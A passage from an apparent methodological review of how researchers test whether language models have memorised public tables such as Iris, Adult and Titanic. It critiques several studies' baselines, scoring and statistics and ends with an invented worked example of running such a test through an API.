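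The printed Iris question is about the sepal length of a setosa flower, and the options are 6.1, 5.1, 5.0, 6.8 and 7.0. Setosa flowers are small, with sepals about 5 centimetres long, so only 5.1 and 5.0 are plausible. A model using only this fact would be right half the time on such questions. The best of the six models scored 53% on Iris.

The high scores on the "like" versions show that 20% is not a neutral benchmark. In these tables, a cell has no connection with the rest of its row. According to the first version of the study, the wrong options are random draws from the same column as the right one. If so, even a model that had learned exactly how common each value was would get about 20% right, because nothing would distinguish the right value from the others. Silvestri and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to what models have learned about the columns, but this can help only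 if the right and wrong options differ in how typical they are.

The questions apparently favour unusual rows. About 95% of the people in Adult have a capital loss of 0, yet none of the five options in the printed question does, and two of them give ages over 80. Random draws from the real columns would almost never produce such a set. In the synthetic table, the bias seems to lower scores rather than raise them. No model can have seen that table, but on its obfuscated version Llama-8B got only 9% right, almost four standard deviations below chance, and no other model got more than 14%. The preference for unusual rows may explain this, because a model that picks the most ordinary value will tend to miss an unusual one.

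The two programs that use the frequency of each value are therefore better benchmarks than random guessing. None of the models did significantly better than either program on Adult. Since Llama-70B scored 72% there, both programs must have scored at least about 60%. On Credit, only Qwen-32B beat at least one of them. Four models did so on Titanic and five on Iris, so the evidence of exposure is stronger for these two tables. However, the programs treat each column separately, so a language model could beat them on a table it had never seen by using general knowledge, such as that first-class tickets cost more and that small flowers have short petals.

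The swapped and obfuscated versions also fail to separate exposure from general knowledge. The models did much worse on these versions of Titanic, which Silvestri and colleagues interpret as a sign of knowledge tied to the original table. But a person who had never seen the passenger list would also do worse with the men and women swapped or every category replaced by a code.

On Credit, four of the six models did better on the obfuscated table than on the real one. Llama-70B scored 39% on the real table and 68% on the obfuscated one. The first version of the study suggests that models can exploit statistical regularities in this table. If they can do so without column names, a good score on the real table is weak evidence of exposure. However, the obfuscated table keeps the original numbers, so a model might still recognise them.

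Silvestri and colleagues also tried hiding or changing half of the columns instead of a fifth. This often made the existence questions easier, which they found somewhat surprising. A possible explanation is that the models judged rows by plausibility, since a copy with more changes is more likely to contain something odd. The completion results were mixed. Qwen-32B improved from 71% to 79% on Adult and from 47% to 69% on Iris, but fell from 81% to 28% on Credit. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 changed few of the verdicts, which is useful for testing models that don't accept a temperature of 0.

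The synthetic table and the mushroom table show that the method doesn't flag everything, but they can't measure how often general knowledge causes a false positive, because the synthetic columns have no meaning and the models had little success with mushrooms of any kind. A better control would be a new table with familiar columns, such as income data from a survey done after the model's training. If models also beat random guessing on that table, the rule would be wrong.

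Multiple-choice questions can give good evidence if all the options look equally plausible to someone who hasn't seen the table. For Adult, a tester could ask only for the survey weight and take the four wrong options from other people in the file. The weights have little to do with a person's other attributes, so a model without exposure should get about 20% right. With 200 questions, a score of 30% would be 3.5 standard deviations above chance. A model with only a faint memory of the weights might score that high while failing every feature completion test.

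### Are the older tests too coarse?

Silvestri and colleagues criticise verbatim tests partly because the same six models scored near zero on Adult and Titanic in a rerun of the older tests. They also object that these tests have no rule for interpreting intermediate results.

However, the results of this rerun contain a contradiction. Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly in the row completion test, but got 0 of 250 first tokens right. A correct row must begin with the correct token, and both tests use the same prompts in the original method. The six models also got 0 of 250 first tokens right on Titanic, where they could have got them right by counting if the rows in that copy begin with passenger numbers, or been right about half the time by guessing if the rows begin with whether the passenger survived.

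The most likely explanation is a fault in the scoring, such as an extra space or a difference in how the first token was split. If the first token scores are wrong, the other near-zero scores need checking too. The Iris counts are also less informative than they look, because the file has only 150 rows, so at least 100 of the 250 requests must have been for a row already requested.

The criticism that the older tests lack a statistical rule is fair, but Silvestri and colleagues' example is not very ambiguous. Qwen-32B completed 73% of the Iris rows and Llama-8B completed 2%, which suggests that Qwen-32B had memorised much of the table and gives no good evidence that Llama-8B had. The researchers' own questions lead to the same two conclusions.

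On Diabetes, the older tests found evidence of contamination that the questions missed. Llama-70B got 18% of the completion questions right, and the study reports no contamination. But when Bordt and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the top of the Diabetes file, it reproduced at least one complete following row exactly. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and a model that reproduces the first rows may not have memorised any others. Even so, at least one Llama model was almost certainly trained on part of this file.

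The choice of columns may have contributed to the miss. Among numerical columns, the method gives priority to those with a large variance. If it measures variance in the original units, the pedigree score ranks last in Diabetes, because most of its values lie between 0 and 1 while insulin levels run into the hundreds. Yet the pedigree score is the column that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised almost completely. Llama-70B also scored 42% on the obfuscated version of Diabetes, more than twice its score on the real one. It could evidently answer many of these questions, but did worse when the meaning of the columns wasn't hidden.

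Silvestri and colleagues say their method can show contamination but cannot rule it out, so the Diabetes result is consistent with how they interpret a negative verdict. But it counts against the broader claim that questions are more sensitive than verbatim tests. Questions may be more sensitive for some tables, but the extra detections on Adult and Titanic could also be false positives. To settle this, researchers would have to add tables to a model's training data and then test for them, which the paper recommends for future work.

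### Hiding a class

Garnelo and Czarnecki's test of Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, hides one class from the examples in the prompt. Claude labelled rows from the hidden class almost perfectly in Iris and a breast cancer table, while all eight conventional classifiers scored zero.

The prompt doesn't name the table, and it replaces the column names and classes with numbers. For Iris, the model sees four columns headed 0 to 3 and labels such as 0 and 1. To use any knowledge of Iris, it has to recognise the measurements. Recognising them would be good evidence that it had been trained on them or on something close to them.

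But a model could find the missing class without recognising the dataset. According to the prompt, labels are "non-negative integers starting from 0", so if the examples contain only classes 0 and 2, class 1 must be missing. If they contain only 0 and 1, a group of very different flowers might well be class 2. The inference is even easier for tables with two classes, because the prompt includes a sentence left over from an earlier version of the experiment that defines True as class 1 and False as class 0. A model given only examples of class 0 can therefore infer that class 1 exists.

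If the virginica flowers are removed from Iris, the examples contain only setosa, with petals up to 1.9 centimetres long, and versicolor, with petals up to 5.1 centimetres. Many virginica petals are longer than that, some by more than a centimetre. A few virginica flowers would look like versicolor if they were presented one at a time. However, as Garnelo and Czarnecki describe the test, all the rows to be classified come from the hidden class. A model that detected that the group as a whole was unlike the examples could label every row 2 and get a perfect score.

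The conventional classifiers' zero scores don't rule this out, because they reflect a restriction on what these programs can output. A program that detects unusual points and gives them the next unused label would be a fairer comparison and might do well on Iris.

The breast cancer result is harder to explain by inference. Claude recovered nearly all the labels in that table, which has 30 columns. Yet in the same paper, it generally got worse at classification as the number of columns grew, and with 16 or more it often did no better than always naming the most common class. However, one or two columns may be enough to spot that a whole group of tumours has larger measurements than the examples.

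Two changes would make the test much more convincing. The tester could use the original class names, such as the three species in Iris, tell the model nothing about the missing one, and check whether it appears in the answers. Replacing the class numbers with unordered codes, such as 58, 13 and 71, would also stop the model from inferring the missing class, but the model could not remember a code that was never in the original table. For a well-known table like Iris, recovering the missing name would show only dataset knowledge. The tester could also run the same test on new tables whose classes are just as easy to tell apart. If the model recovered hidden classes there too, the results on the old tables would not be evidence of exposure.

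Garnelo and Czarnecki included two synthetic tables in the test, but both have 32 columns and rules that were hard for Claude to learn, so they are poor stand-ins for Iris. The test was cheap, with 475 planned requests and an input cost of $85 for 19 tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki use the results to decide which tables to leave out of their other experiments, so a false positive does little harm. It removes a usable table but doesn't make the model look better than it is.

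### Completing a row with plausible values

Models can also reproduce a table's statistics without being able to recite its rows. Bordt and colleagues looked for this in a 2023 workshop paper with a conditional completion test, in which the model continues a row from its first few values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did at least as well as random draws on Adult. On FICO, they completed some columns well but did significantly worse than random draws on at least one. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the models had learned very little about such columns during training.

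Random draws are an easy benchmark to beat. In the income column of Adult, about 76% of people earn up to $50,000 and 24% earn more. Guessing at random in these proportions is right about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²), while always giving the more common answer is right 76% of the time. A model can therefore beat the benchmark by knowing which answer is more common, and for income it could work that out without having seen the table.

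The test also gets harder partway through an Adult row. The survey weight, in the third column, is nearly unique, so from the fourth column on, the beginning of the row usually fits only one person, and the only valid answer is that person's actual value. For columns such as occupation, though, the model can still use the person's education as a clue.

A model that had learned how common each value was in a FICO column should at least have matched random draws from it. A result below that benchmark therefore suggests that the model had learned the column's name but not its contents.

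### Drawing new rows from an old table

In the same paper, Bordt and colleagues had the models invent complete rows. The prompt gave the names of the table and its columns, and included example rows only from other tables. For California Housing, they plotted the longitude and latitude of the rows GPT-3.5 invented. At low sampling temperatures, the points clustered around the most common locations. At higher temperatures they spread out and resembled the real data, and at very high temperatures some fell outside the area the data cover.

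For each row the model generated at temperature 0.7, they then looked for the real row that shared the most values with it.

| Table | Model | Exact copies of real rows | Values shared with the closest real row | Values that occur in the real column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML Diabetes | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 7.8 of 9 | 99.90% |
| OpenML Diabetes | GPT-4 | 53.3% | 7.3 of 9 | 99.94% |
| Adult | GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 13.3 of 15 | 99.74% |
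| Adult | GPT-4 | 11.4% | 13.7 of 15 | 99.79% |
| California Housing | GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 3.1 of 10 | 99.53% |
| California Housing | GPT-4 | 10.4% | 4.4 of 10 | 99.64% |

More than half of the "invented" rows for Diabetes were copies, which is direct evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 also copied about a tenth of its rows for Adult and California Housing, but these were mostly the first ten rows of each file, repeated many times.

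GPT-3.5's rows for Adult share an average of 13.3 of 15 values with the closest real row. Real Adult rows share almost as many, 12.7, with the closest other row in the table, because many people have the same country, the same working hours and no capital gains. For California Housing, the figures are 3.1 for GPT-3.5's rows and 3.07 for the real ones. On this measure, GPT-3.5's rows were about as close to the data as a new sample of districts would have been.

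Realistic rows are weaker evidence of exposure than they appear. The relation between longitude and latitude in the housing table follows the shape of California, which a model can learn from many other sources. Districts with more households also have more rooms, and richer districts have more expensive houses. A close match in the correlations may therefore reflect knowledge of the state. It would be stronger evidence if the model reproduced oddities of the file, such as its recording of every house value above $500,000 as 500,001, because a model could not get that number from a map or general description of California.

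A model can also have seen part of a table without learning its statistics. The workshop paper includes a second diabetes table, from the software library scikit-learn. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both recited its opening rows, but the correlations in the new rows they generated did not match those in the real table. So failing to reproduce a table's statistics is no stronger evidence against exposure than failing to recite its rows.

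The best evidence of exposure in the housing rows GPT-3.5 generated is in their individual values. A thousand rows contain 10,000 values, and 99.53% occur in the corresponding column of the real table, so only about 47 don't. Many columns hold whole numbers that a guess would often match, but median income has four decimals, as in 8.3252. Even if all 47 unmatched values were incomes, about 950 of the 1,000 incomes would still appear in the real table. There are 10,000 four-decimal numbers between 3 and 4 alone, and the whole table has only 20,640 rows, so invented incomes would have failed to match far more often.

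In the feature completion test, GPT-3.5 could not give the right income for any of 250 districts. It had apparently learned many of the numbers in the column, or a few that it used repeatedly, without learning which districts they belonged to.

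## How much does having seen a table raise a model's scores?

A model's score on a table it has seen depends on recall, on general knowledge of what the columns mean, and on how hard the table is to predict. Isolating the effect of exposure would require a copy of the model trained without the table, which outsiders never have for a commercial model. Researchers have instead varied the table, the time period or the model and measured the change in score.

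### One table in four versions

Bordt and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from January 2024. Each prompt contained 20 rows with their answers, followed by one row without, and the model had to supply the missing answer, such as whether a patient tested positive for diabetes. They presented every table in four versions:

- The original version keeps the values and column names of the file, and the prompt names the dataset.
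- The perturbed version changes digits slightly, by about 1%, and replaces names and other unique identifiers.
- The task version also renames columns and categories, writes numbers with two decimals, and describes the task in general terms.
- The statistical version calls the columns X1, X2 and so on, turns categories into numbers, and rescales every column to a mean of zero and the same variance.

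The first flower in the Iris file looks like this in each version:

| Version | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Iris-setosa |
| Perturbed | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Iris-setosa |
| Task | 5.21 | 3.43 | 1.30 | 0.19 | Setosa |
| Statistical | 2.65 | −2.76 | 4.69 | 4.33 | 0 |

The disguise is imperfect for Iris, because the task prompt still mentions the Iris plant and "Setosa" identifies the dataset to anyone who knows it. But the changes left the prediction problem about as hard as before. When Bordt and colleagues trained logistic regression on each version of the five older tables, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.

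GPT-4's accuracy did change. The table below covers nine of the ten datasets and lists the memorised ones first. The last column gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the original data.

| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% | 86% |
| OpenML Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% | 78% |
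| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| ACS Income | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% | 80% |
| ICU | 69% | 71% | 71% | 55% | 77% |
| FICO | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% | 70% |
| ACS Travel | 62% | 62% | 65% | 48% | 64% |

GPT-4 lost an average of six points between the original and task versions of the memorised tables, and nothing on the new ones. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorisation inflates estimates of how well a model predicts. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is very uncertain. Titanic accounts for half of the fall, and without it the average is four points. The standard error of the six-point average is nearly three points because there are only five tables and their results differ so much. GPT-3.5 lost three points on the same tables.

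Titanic is a special case because the original version shows each passenger's name. Gradient-boosted trees reached 80% on this table, so GPT-4's 96% is far higher than seems possible from the other columns. Without the names, GPT-4 did about as well as the trees. GPT-4 may have learned who survived from the many books and websites that list the survivors rather than from the Kaggle file. Either way, the 96% is not a valid measure of prediction.

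The comparison with logistic regression also changed. Bordt and colleagues write that GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five memorised tables in the original version, although their published accuracies show this only for Titanic and Iris. In the task version, GPT-4 was ahead only on Titanic, by one point. It was ahead on none of the new tables in their original version. Someone who had tested only the original versions of the memorised tables would have thought GPT-4 slightly better than logistic regression on average (89% against 88%), when it was probably worse.

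### Remembering a row without using it

GPT-3.5 could fill in nearly all the missing names in the Titanic table, yet it predicted survival with only 81% accuracy and lost just three points when the names changed. GPT-4 could supply almost every pedigree score in the Diabetes table, but it got only 74% of the diagnoses right. If it had recalled the diagnoses from memory, it should have got nearly all of them right. Perhaps it estimated answers it could have recalled because the prompt asked it to act as a doctor and give its best overall prediction.

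A pass on a verbatim test therefore shows that a score may be inflated, but it is a poor guide to how much. This supports the complaint by Silvestri and colleagues that such tests are too coarse for this purpose. The size of the effect needs a separate measurement.

Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, using the same prompts. On the older tables, each model scored about three points lower on the task version than on the original, as GPT-3.5 had. Neither showed a clear fall on the newer tables, but the researchers caution that those tables may have been in these models' training data. They also note that the open models they tested had mostly memorised only the opening rows, with Iris as the main exception. This makes the three-point fall harder to explain as recall. The models may have retained something about the rows that they could not reproduce,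 or the new column names and rounded numbers may have been harder for them to use.

Iris gives the most consistent result. All four models lost between three and seven points when a few digits changed, while logistic regression lost nothing. But the table has only 150 flowers, so a four-point drop amounts to six flowers. The file also gives measurements to just one decimal place, so the smallest possible change to a petal length of 1.4 is 7%, not 1%.

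In a different task, *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) found no significant benefit from recognition. It had GPT-5.5 predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, and separately asked the model in five ways whether it remembered the decision. For papers submitted to the conference ICLR, the predictions were correct for 58% of the 121 papers GPT-5.5 claimed to remember and 65% of the 78 others. For papers from the preprint server arXiv, the figures were 67% of 142 and 66% of 57. Neither difference was statistically significant.

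GPT-5.5 apparently recognised many papers without knowing what had happened to them. When it claimed to remember ICLR decisions, its answers were no better than chance after allowing for its tendency to say "accept". A model is less likely to recognise a table without knowing the answers, because each line of a data file usually contains the answer along with the other values. The samples were also small. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the effect of recognition runs from −21 to +7 points for ICLR and from −14 to +16 for arXiv, so a benefit of six points would have been easy to miss.

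### Prices before and after the end of the training data

Exposure had a much larger effect when the answer itself was a widely published number. In a second experiment, Bordt and colleagues gave the models a price on 20 consecutive days and asked for the price on the next day. They used older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with training data up to 2021, and measured the error as

error = average over days of min( |ŷ − y| / |y|, 0.02 ),

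where y is the true price and ŷ the prediction. The limit of 0.02 stops a few very bad predictions from dominating the average. The table compares GPT-4 with a rule that simply repeats the previous day's price.

| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Repeating the last price, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ share index | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| MSCI World share index | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
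| Netflix shares | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |
| US dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| US dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |

For 2022, GPT-4 did worse than the simple rule on every series. For 2020, its average error on the NASDAQ was about one nineteenth of its 2022 error. Share prices swung widely in 2020 because of the pandemic, so no forecaster could have come so close, and GPT-4 must have been recalling the index. The evidence is weaker for the yuan, where the difference between the two years is smaller and might partly be because 2020 was calmer. Bordt and colleagues give the simple rule's error only for 2022.

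This comparison avoids a weakness of the four-version experiment, because the old and new data come from the same series and the prompts have the same form. However, the task is very close to a row completion test, since the answer is the next item in a memorised sequence. The comparison therefore shows how large the effect can get, but it doesn't measure the effect when a model classifies patients or flowers.

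### Learning the format of the answer

Further training on tables can raise a model's scores for reasons other than exposure to the test rows. In *The Illusion of Generalization*, Gorla and Puduppully examined this for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama-3-8B trained further on millions of public tables. On 65 of the 165 Kaggle tables they used, Tabula-8B did no better than always giving the most common answer.

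They searched the training tables for distinctive names, combinations of values, and facts that would give the answer away. They found some form of contamination in eight of the ten tables on which the model was most accurate. For example, individual days from a table of Bitcoin prices appeared in up to four training tables, along with the closing price that the model was supposed to predict.

For another table, from the exercise company Peloton, the task is to predict the weekday of a workout. None of the table's rows turned up in the training data, but a search for one of its dates together with the right weekday found 844 matches in unrelated tables, including records of transit delays in Toronto. A model could therefore answer from memory without having seen the table, and a search for the table's rows would not reveal this.

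Gorla and Puduppully looked for contamination only among the tables with the highest scores. Tables with low scores may have been in the training data just as often, in which case exposure would explain less than the search suggests. A fair test would also search for a random selection of the other tables.

Gorla and Puduppully's comparison between models is more informative. Training on general instructions, without any tables, raised Llama-3-8B's mean accuracy on 119 classification tables from 47.7% to 58.6%, while Tabula-8B reached 63.5%. Instruction training alone therefore produced about 69% of the improvement. They also say that the instruction-trained model recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, but this figure makes it look better than it was. On average, it scored only 1.6 points higher than always giving the most common answer would, compared with 6.5 points higher for Tabula-8B.

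On the other tables, the model has to place a number, such as a price, in one of four ranges. The researchers gave the instruction-trained model 10,000 extra examples of this answer format from 20 tables, which they then left out of the test. On the remaining 26 tables, its lead over always guessing the most common answer rose from 5.6 to 25.8 points, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. Familiarity with the format therefore closed 71.3% of the gap between the two models.

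What remained of the gap came entirely from financial data:

| Tables | Number | Tabula-8B's lead over the most common answer | Lead of the model trained only on instructions and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 points | 48.2 points |
| Other | 14 | 6.5 points | 6.7 points |

The 17.9-point difference on financial tables is the closest the study comes to estimating how much exposure raised the model's scores, but it is probably too high. The prompts for some of these tables include an "adjusted" closing price, which is often the same as the closing price the model has to predict. Tabula-8B may have learned this shortcut from other price files in its training data, in which case it would do well even on price tables it had never seen.

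### Film recommendations

Researchers sometimes estimate the effect of memorisation by checking whether models that remember more also score higher. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) did this for MovieLens-1M in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*. At temperature 0, they asked nine models for the title matching each film ID and for the next film in each user's list of ratings. They also gave each model most of a user's history and asked for 50 recommendations. The last column below is the share of users whose first recommendation was one of the films held back.

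| Model | Titles recalled | Next films recalled | First recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 9.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.5% | 8.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
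| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6.5% | 2.2% |

A later paper cites this study for rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, but the two are not comparable. The 80.76% is GPT-4o's recall of titles alone, while the 12.9% is an average over titles, user profiles and ratings. Llama 3.1 405B recalled 15.1% of the titles.

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that recommendation performance is closely tied to memorisation. Models that recalled more titles tended to recommend better, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. But larger models are generally better at both tasks, which could explain the correlation. There were also exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B recalled half as many titles as Llama 3.1 405B but made better first recommendations. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B recalled about the same share of titles, but one was four times as successful at recommending as the other.

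Knowing the titles also doesn't tell a model what a user watched next. The ratings file does contain that information, but the rank correlation between recall of that file and recommendation success is only about 0.45, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with nine models. Llama 3.3 70B recalled the fewest entries from that file and had the third-best recommendations.

The recall figures for users and ratings are doubtful. According to Di Palma and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B gave the exact gender, age, occupation and postcode of 11% of users, but recalled only 2% of the titles. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, which tested Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, could not extract the user or rating files with any method it tried. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) asked models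 to name the last film in a user's history, given all the earlier ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got about 0.03% right, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B about 0.22%.

### Recall, meaning and difficulty

Old tables are often easier than new ones, so comparing scores on the two groups directly exaggerates the effect of exposure. In the four-version experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on the original data averaged 89% on the five memorised tables and 69% on the four new ones shown above. Logistic regression, which can't have memorised any of the tables, averaged 88% and 73%, so difficulty accounts for about 15 points of GPT-4's 20-point gap. The remaining five points are close to the six-point fall that Bordt and colleagues found when they altered the tables.

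The meaning of the columns mattered more than recall. GPT-4 scored lower on the statistical versions than on the task versions, by about 8 points on the memorised tables and 15 on the four new ones. A model can use what it learned in training about glucose and body mass index to make a sensible guess about diabetes from few examples. This knowledge is not contamination, because it helps equally with patients who were not in the training data. Bordt and colleagues did not find the same loss on Spaceship Titanic, which they suggest is because its column names describe a fictional world.

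Without meaningful names, a model has to learn from the examples alone. Bordt and colleagues tested how well models do this using artificial data in which a random linear rule determined the answer. With two columns and 20 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as good as logistic regression. With more columns, the language models fell behind. With eight columns, GPT-4 needed 200 examples to match a program that copies the answer of the most similar row.

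The statistical version removes the names and the natural scale of the numbers together, so it can't show which of them mattered. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* changed them separately on six tables, using small GPT-4.1 models. Anonymising the column names had weak, inconsistent effects. Replacing each number with its decile, from 0 for the lowest tenth of values to 9 for the highest, pushed the models' scores towards chance on the tables where they had beaten it. Logistic regression trained on the same deciles scored only slightly worse than before.

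This result could mean that the models recognised exact values from training, or that they relied on general knowledge, since a glucose reading of 148 has a medical meaning and "decile 7" has much less. The change lowered accuracy more on famous tables than on obscure ones, which could also reflect either memorisation or the models' higher initial accuracy on the famous tables, which left them more to lose. The paper therefore does not claim that the models had memorised the tables.

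*Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) separates recall from skill in another way, when models correct errors in tables. It puts the same kinds of error into tables with renamed entities. A model can correct a misspelt city if it knows the city, but for an invented name it has to use clues in the rest of the table. The same design would suit prediction on Titanic, with fictional passengers replacing the real ones.

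### What a causal estimate would need

The effect of exposure on a table is the difference between two scores,

effect = score of a model trained with the table − score of the same model trained without it,

where everything else about the training is the same. None of the experiments above measures both. Inserting tables into the training data at random, as Bordt and colleagues would have liked to do, would make this possible. Random choice matters because famous tables differ from obscure ones in age, difficulty and subject, and any of these can affect the score.

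Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, came closer to this design. They fine-tuned the open model Vicuna-7B on a random tenth of MovieLens-1M, and compared three recommendation systems built on the altered model with the same systems built on the original. All three improved. When they fine-tuned the model on data from other sources instead, all three got worse, so further training does not raise scores by itself.

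The experiment's design is more useful than its figures. The score 0.7823 appears for four combinations of method and dataset in the main results, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of having seen the test ratings from the benefit of training on more ratings of the same kind.

A developer could solve this problem by putting a random half of each table's rows into the training data, keeping the other half out, and testing the model on both. A higher score on the first half would show the effect of having seen those particular rows. Comparing the model's score on the unseen half with that of a model trained on none of the rows would show what the first model had learned about the table in general. The developer should also vary the number of copies in the training data, because a table that appears once may have no effect while one that appears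 a hundred times has a large one.

Such a study would need roughly 35 tables to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of three points, if true effects vary as much as the drops in GPT-4's scores between the original and task versions. Those drops had a standard deviation of about six points across the five memorised tables. *Hubble* shows that planting texts at random in training data is feasible for models with up to 8 billion parameters, though none of its planted texts were tables.

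One could instead try to make a trained model forget a table and see whether its score falls. Gorla and Puduppully mention this approach, known as machine unlearning, as a possible causal test, but say that current methods are not yet reliable for a training set as large as Tabula-8B's. Unlearning also requires access to the weights, so if a model is available only through an API, only its provider could do it.

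## How should a test through an API be run and reported?

Outsiders can check whether a commercial model reproduces a table from memory before they rely on its scores on that table, although they can't retrain the model with the table left out. Garnelo and Czarnecki suggest that researchers routinely probe for memorisation when they evaluate language models on tables. Several recent papers include such a probe, and they show how easily a tester can misread the result.

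### How recent papers have used the tests

Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, had language models invent survey records from a description of the columns. They wanted to use these records instead of real ones when setting up privacy-protecting software, so copies of real records would have defeated the purpose. They ran the header and row completion tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, using data from the American Community Survey, a Spanish disability survey, and a small survey of people who work in scholarly publishing.

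The tests gave no evidence that any model had memorised rows, but the models identified some surveys more reliably than others. Given the column names and first rows, all three models could name the American survey, and they sometimes identified the Spanish one. For the publishing survey, they gave only names that fit the theme, such as "publishing-industry-diversity-survey". The column names in that file are the survey questions, so a model could infer the theme from them alone.

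Hod and colleagues rightly treat recall of rows and familiarity with a survey as separate findings. However, they report no positive control, a table that the same models could reproduce with the same prompts, so it is unknown how reliably their tests detect memorisation. The American file was also an excerpt modified by the US standards institute NIST, so a model that had memorised the original census file could have failed the tests.

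*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* errs in the opposite direction when it concludes that GPT-4o had memorised a heart disease table. It gives these scores for two of the Tabmemcheck tests:

| Model | Heart, column names | Heart, header test | Adult, column names | Adult, header test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 22% | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 25% |
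| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 13% | 0% | 80% |

Correct column names and realistic rows are evidence only of dataset knowledge. The header score might be evidence of memorisation, but the paper doesn't define the score. GPT-4o scored 55.56%, or five ninths, so perhaps it completed five of nine rows exactly. That would be good evidence that it had memorised the top of the file, because cholesterol readings and heart rates are hard to guess. But if the score counts matching cells or characters, a model could reach 56% by writing typical values.

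The paper also labels tables "unseen" if the models scored 0% on both tests, and suggests that contamination may explain why rival methods did better on the "seen" ones. A score of 0% on both tests can't show that a table was absent from the training data, especially when both cover only the first rows.

In *LLMTabBench*, Grushina, Temirkhanov and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate check on 24 well-known tables. They first gave a model only a table's name and asked it to list the columns. Qwen3-14B passed for 11 tables and GPT-4o-mini for three. For those tables, they then hid random cells and had the model fill them in from the rest of the row. They repeated this on a copy with each column shuffled separately, and called the difference in accuracy the "lift". They counted a lift above 0.10 as a likely leak and one above 0.05 as suspicious.

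Shuffling controls for how common each value is, but it also destroys the relations between columns. A model that has learned that husbands are men will score higher on the real rows of Adult than on the shuffled ones, even if the table was not in its training data. Nnona avoided this problem by comparing the model with a classifier trained on the other columns. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the right family relationship for 22 of 25 people in Adult (88%), which is less impressive given that the classifier is right 79% of the time.

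The thresholds are also too low for the sample size. With 50 hidden cells in each version and an accuracy of about 40%, the difference has a standard error of about 0.10, so a lift above 0.05 would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The published figures are also inconsistent. Grushina and colleagues report a lift of 0.13 in their text for a table of biodegradable chemicals, but their results table gives −0.08, using random guessing instead of shuffled rows as the baseline. In the same results table, Qwen3-14B fills in only 1% of the cells in a breast cancer table correctly, where random guesses would get 38% right. A score that low suggests wrongly formatted answers or a scoring fault, and a tester should find the cause before recording a negative result.

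Their comparison with newer data is more convincing. On eight tables published after October 2024, the language models' classification AUC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower than on the old tables, and the AUC of TabPFN, the model built for tables, was 0.07 lower. So the new tables were probably just harder, although eight tables are too few to rule out a contamination effect of a few hundredths.

### A worked example

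Suppose a researcher wants to know how well an API model predicts plant disease, and plans to use a public table called Orchard. The table and its results are invented for this example. Each of its 5,000 rows gives an apple tree's height, variety, planting year, soil acidity and trunk cross-section, and whether the tree had canker.

The researcher first looks for the copy of the file that people are most likely to have downloaded. The three copies are the original CSV in a university archive, a Kaggle copy with semicolons, and a version in a software library with the rows shuffled. Most tutorials load the archive copy, so the main tests use that one. The researcher records its checksum, a short code computed from the contents, so that others can confirm they have the same file.

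The researcher then checks the data before sending any queries. She excludes twelve duplicate rows from the test. Trunk cross-sections are recorded to two decimal places, and the most common value occurs only four times in the file (0.08%), so this column suits the feature completion test. Tabmemcheck's row independence test shows that neighbouring trees resemble each other, so the baseline for the first token test has to come from a predictor trained on the preceding rows. That predictor is right 31% of the time.

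The researcher then fixes the settings:

- The request names a dated version of the model.
- Web search, file access and code execution are off, and so is reasoning if the API allows it.
- The temperature is 0. If the model doesn't accept that, the researcher decides in advance how many attempts each row gets and allows the control tables the same number.
- Every query starts a new conversation, so that earlier prompts can't supply the answer.

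Any trial runs to improve the prompt use other tables, not Orchard.

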